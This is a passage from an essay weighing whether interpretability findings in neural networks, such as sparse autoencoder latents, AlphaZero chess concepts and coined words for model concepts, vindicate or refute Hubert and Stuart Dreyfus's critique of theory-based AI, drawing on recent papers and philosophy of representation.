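Features that recur across networks could be the context-free elements of a theory. But for Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a theory also needs abstract principles, such as laws, rules or programs, that relate its elements. Even a long list of readable features supplies only the elements. They quote the AI researcher Terry Winograd, who wanted to find both the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge and the "forces" that act on them.

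Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought successful networks would threaten the belief that intelligent behaviour requires a formal theory in the mind, and also the more basic belief that every domain has a theory, whether or not anyone has it in mind. But a network that had learned the elements and principles of an everyday domain would support the first belief and prove the second for that domain.

### The case for a learned theory

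Leibniz could only hope for an alphabet of human thoughts. Researchers have since extracted millions of latents from a single language model, and many have names anyone can understand. The model reuses these latents in different settings, and they affect what it does. For example, replacing the Texas latents changed its answer about Dallas. Under Newell and Simon's definition, an expression designates something if it lets the machine's behaviour depend on that thing, so these latents designate Texas.

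In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally that training data inherit regularities from the world, and that a network must have captured some of them to get new cases right. They conclude that the network's internal steps contain an implicit explanation that researchers can try to extract. They define such structure as compressibility. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce a long list of a pendulum's positions over time.

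Arithmetic is another example. A list of the sums of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. A child can work out all of them from the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. The rule also works for larger numbers, which the list does not cover.

This argument is convincing for networks that generalise well, but it doesn't show that people could understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat human understanding as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and accept that their field can't succeed if the conjecture is false.

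### Too many elements

If a theory is a kind of compression, having millions of latents is partly a weakness. An autoencoder with one latent for every example could reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. Similarly, in Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

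The Dreyfus brothers thought common sense might be know-how, meaning "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases". Over a hundred latents for the word "the", each for a different setting, look more like know-how than like an alphabet. Still, a large vocabulary of latents is compatible with a theory if a few principles connect them, just as English has a great many words but far fewer rules of grammar.

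A complete map of the connections may not reveal those principles, either. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that this was not enough to understand it.

### Weak and strong forms of the feature hypothesis

Researchers often say that networks represent features as directions. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, distinguishes two forms of this hypothesis. The weak form is that networks represent many features this way. The strong form is that they represent everything this way, so that all their computation consists of operations on directions. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form but that the strong form is probably false.

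Neither form implies that people can understand the directions. That requires the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. A catalogue of labelled features would fully describe a network only if both this assumption and the strong form were true.

Smith uses a counter to show how the assumption could fail. Suppose a program repeats a step several times and keeps count. A network could store the count as a direction, but the count would match nothing in the input or the output, so someone reading the texts that activate the direction might find no pattern. Smith borrows Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. On this view, a direction's meaning is its role in the network, which may change from one computation to another. In small language models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence,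 although the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific.

A direction whose role changes is not a context-free element. A counter, however, could have one fixed role that a programmer can state exactly, and so belong in a theory of the *network* without being an element of the *domain*. Interpretability researchers want to explain the network, while the rationalists whom the Dreyfus brothers criticised wanted to explain the domain, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

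### Knowledge that is not written down

The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned the assumption that whatever a system knows must be written down in some part of it. A mental picture of the board wouldn't explain how a chess player finds a legal move, because the player would still have to find a legal move on the picture, which is nearly the same problem. At some point the system must do the right thing without consulting anything. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. A player's brain may have many mechanisms that together keep the player's knight moves legal, and no part that represents the rule.

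Researchers did not find latents for all the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name. The missing latents may still be undiscovered, but if some of the knowledge is tacit, they may not exist. Likewise, "plural subjects take plural verbs" is a short rule that accurately describes what Llama does, but Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce most of that behaviour. There may be no part of the network that represents the rule explicitly.

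The evidence for tacit knowledge in language models comes mostly from failures to find explicit knowledge, so a better search could overturn it. Even if a network does have tacit knowledge, this might show that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory in the mind, but it would leave open whether the domain has a theory. A pocket calculator, for example, contains no statement of the laws of arithmetic, but arithmetic still has a theory.

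### Are latents the parts of meanings?

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether latents undermine holism about meaning, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism because, much as in Churchland's theory, they place words with similar meanings close together, and the same words can be neighbours in two models even if their coordinates differ.

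Latents suggest a rival view, that word meanings are made of basic parts. "King" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each to some degree. Grindrod argues that this view doesn't follow from the fact that an autoencoder rebuilds each pattern by adding latents together. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. The same strip will often fit several words, but a strip of paper is not part of a word's meaning.

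Grindrod also looked at which latents are active on particular words. In the sentence from *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth", only four of Bricken and colleagues' latents are noticeably active on "growing". One responds to forms of "grow" and another to words ending in "-ing". The third seems to respond to first-person statements about the passage of time, and the fourth to verbs that involve parts of the body. The latent for "grow" supplies nearly all the meaning, so the others hardly look like ingredients of the word's meaning. Grindrod picked this unusually clean case by hand, but a random sample of 25 latents from a Gemma model is no more promising. It includes latents for roofs, air conditioning and video compression standards.

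Grindrod therefore places latents alongside words, as extra points in the same web of similarities. He says this requires the features to be countable. Latents are directions, and another direction always lies between any two, so the features might form a continuum instead of a web of separate points. Grindrod answers that nobody would expect a meaningful feature halfway between those for salt and air conditioning.

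Grindrod's account needs gaps between features rather than countability, because it compares models by their words' nearest neighbours. Fractions are countable, but there is always another fraction between any two, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour. Grindrod comes close to this condition when he says that the space should be discrete, at least in part. He could also do without gaps by comparing distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did, because distances make sense in a continuum too.

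The salt example doesn't show that there are gaps. If features add up, the pattern halfway between the two already means that both features are present at half strength. Researchers could test whether the midpoint is also a feature in its own right by looking for later units that respond to it but to neither end. For hue or height, intermediate values clearly mean something, and Grindrod allows for exceptions such as "tall".

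Any one autoencoder automatically meets the condition because it has a finite number of latents. But another training run would produce a partly different set, so the system of meanings would depend on the random initialization.

Even if Grindrod is right, holism about meaning doesn't rule out a theory. Force in Newtonian mechanics is hard to explain without mentioning mass and acceleration, yet mechanics is still a theory. The Dreyfuses' holism was also much broader, covering skills, purposes and culture as well as words.

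### Chess concepts without names

The brothers expected that the patterns a unit detects would almost never have a name. That would not matter much to a theory if people could still learn to use the patterns. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they could, using AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to another player, who can then use it, so a concept doesn't need a name.

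They searched for concepts in four steps:

1. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to require advanced knowledge.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that favoured the preferred line at every step.
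3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the direction, and kept the concept if this helped in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept only directions that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Three of them saw 12 puzzles at each stage and one saw 16, so their combined total rose from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24. There was no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

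One concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats, because the pawn's new position makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards. No short phrase captures the idea, but a strong player can evidently begin to learn it.

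These results partly support each side. AlphaZero's network contains directions that someone can teach, which is more than the brothers' invented names would lead us to expect. But Schut and colleagues studied only one network and its earlier versions, so they did not apply Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 test of whether different networks find the same features. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than rules, as Dreyfus thought experts do, and several of AlphaZero's moves went against rules they already knew, such as not trading a queen for less valuable pieces.

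### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues suggest in their position paper coining new words for machine concepts. They think familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts where there are none. The well-known sentiment unit, for example, probably differs from human sentiment in ways the label hides. A new word would be a reminder that we still have to find out what the unit responds to.

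They also propose a way to make such words. Researchers add one new word to a language model's vocabulary, put it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. They then adjust only the numbers that represent the new word, until the model is more likely to give the first kind of response. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new word closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

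They then asked the model what each word meant and put its description in the request instead of the word. This closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. Some of the descriptions were not ones a person would choose. For example, when asked for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, Google's Gemma gave "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median length for Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, so "lack" apparently means something close to "brief" for both models.

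Unlike the Dreyfuses' "dax", which fits its unit by definition, a coined word can fail. It is useful only if it has the intended effect in sentences it was not trained on.

However, most of the concepts in these experiments already had ordinary names. The closest thing to a machine's own concept was a word trained on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. In the position paper's experiment, requests for extremely good answers in this sense produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, only slightly higher than the 3.2 for requests for extremely *not* good answers. The method also shows which words control the model but doesn't identify the hidden features responsible.

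### What makes an activation a representation?

Everyone in these disputes assumes that some internal states represent something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction, from its content, such as Texas. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. They can sometimes find a vehicle easily while its content remains unclear, and different networks can represent the same content with different vehicles.

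The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to *mis*represent the property by indicating it when it is absent. The first two are close to the tests of correlation and intervention that researchers already use. The third is more demanding. A latent for Arabic can meet it, since the latent would be wrong if it fired on Hebrew. A dax detector can never be wrong, so by Harding's standard the brothers' invented features are not representations.

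When the Arabic latent activates on Hebrew text, it could be misrepresenting Hebrew as Arabic or correctly representing "Arabic or occasionally Hebrew". Philosophers have proposed that content depends on a state's usual causes, its effects, its training history or its relations to other states. Experiments can measure all of these, but they can't show which one determines content.

Even genuine representations may not form a theory. Williams and colleagues report David Chalmers's point that a representation might stand for an object, a property or a whole proposition. "Paris" and "capital" are vocabulary for stating propositions such as "Paris is the capital of France", which can be true or false. Theories are made of propositions, and it is unclear whether or how networks build representations of propositions out of simpler ones. The Dallas example doesn't help much, because state capitals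 are largely arbitrary facts, and no account of them could be better than a list.

To hold a theory, a system would also have to take the theory's propositions to be true. Several groups have found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some of these directions worked poorly on new kinds of statements. They argue that an internal state is a belief only if the system uses it in the right way, and that a state can be more or less like a belief.

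Williams and colleagues also reject the search for the one true way to divide up a network. For them, the best division depends on what one wants to explain, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, since they believe that each model has a unique ideal explanation. If Williams and colleagues are right, a network is like the chair in Wittgenstein's example and has no single correct division into parts.

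### From rules to optimisation

Shakeri's Heideggerian critique in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) applies whether or not anyone can read the features. Shakeri grants that neural networks escaped Dreyfus's criticism of rules and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what machines would achieve, but objects to "optimization as ontology". He argues that a network trained to minimise a number treats everything as something to calculate and compare, and cannot assess whether that is appropriate. It can assign 60 per cent confidence to one interpretation and 40 per cent to another, but it can't recognise that a situation calls for commitment.

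One of his examples is softmax, the function that decides how much a model's attention layer draws on each word:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the relevance score of word i. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every score does not change the weights, but adding a fourth word with a score of 2 reduces the first weight to 0.40. Shakeri takes this to mean that nothing has significance of its own, only more or less significance than its competitors. The arithmetic is correct for attention weights but doesn't extend to the whole network. The activations of hidden units in other layers don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one unit can be fully active regardless of the others.

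Shakeri thinks that networks contain something like a theory. He says it emerges in training, but nobody can read it "because the theory is never written". He adds that people could not fully put it into words even in principle, because it has too many dimensions. That doesn't follow, since a sphere in a billion dimensions can be defined in one line. Whether a network's structure has a short description depends on the regularities in that structure, which researchers can investigate.

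Shakeri's main objection is harder to test. He calls his reading an interpretation and denies that softmax literally is anything Heidegger described, so no experiment on softmax could refute it. Finding a complete and readable theory inside a network would not answer the objection either, because optimisation would still have produced that theory.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and experiments could at least narrow them.

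| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a feature contribute the same pattern in every context? | Measuring what it adds to the activations in many different contexts |
| Do a few principles connect the features, or is each connection a special case? | Changing one feature and checking whether all the related answers change as the principle predicts |
| Is a piece of knowledge explicit or tacit? | Looking for a state that carries it and changing that state; repeated failure is weak evidence that it is tacit |
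| Are there features between features? | Looking for units that respond to the midpoint of two directions but to neither end |

Hinton's network would be a good place to try the test of principles, though nobody has reported doing so. If it has learned that a father is one generation above his child, raising a person's generation by one step should raise the answer's generation by one step. The same should hold for mothers, uncles and aunts.

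If it worked, the network would have readable elements and a principle that connects them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reasonably call that a theory of part of the domain. Someone who thinks a theory must be stated in symbols that the system consults could still say that the network only behaves as though it had one. A follower of Leibniz would want elements that are ultimate regardless of anyone's purposes, and no experiment on a network of 30 hidden units could establish that. All three would accept the same measurements and disagree only about what "theory" means.
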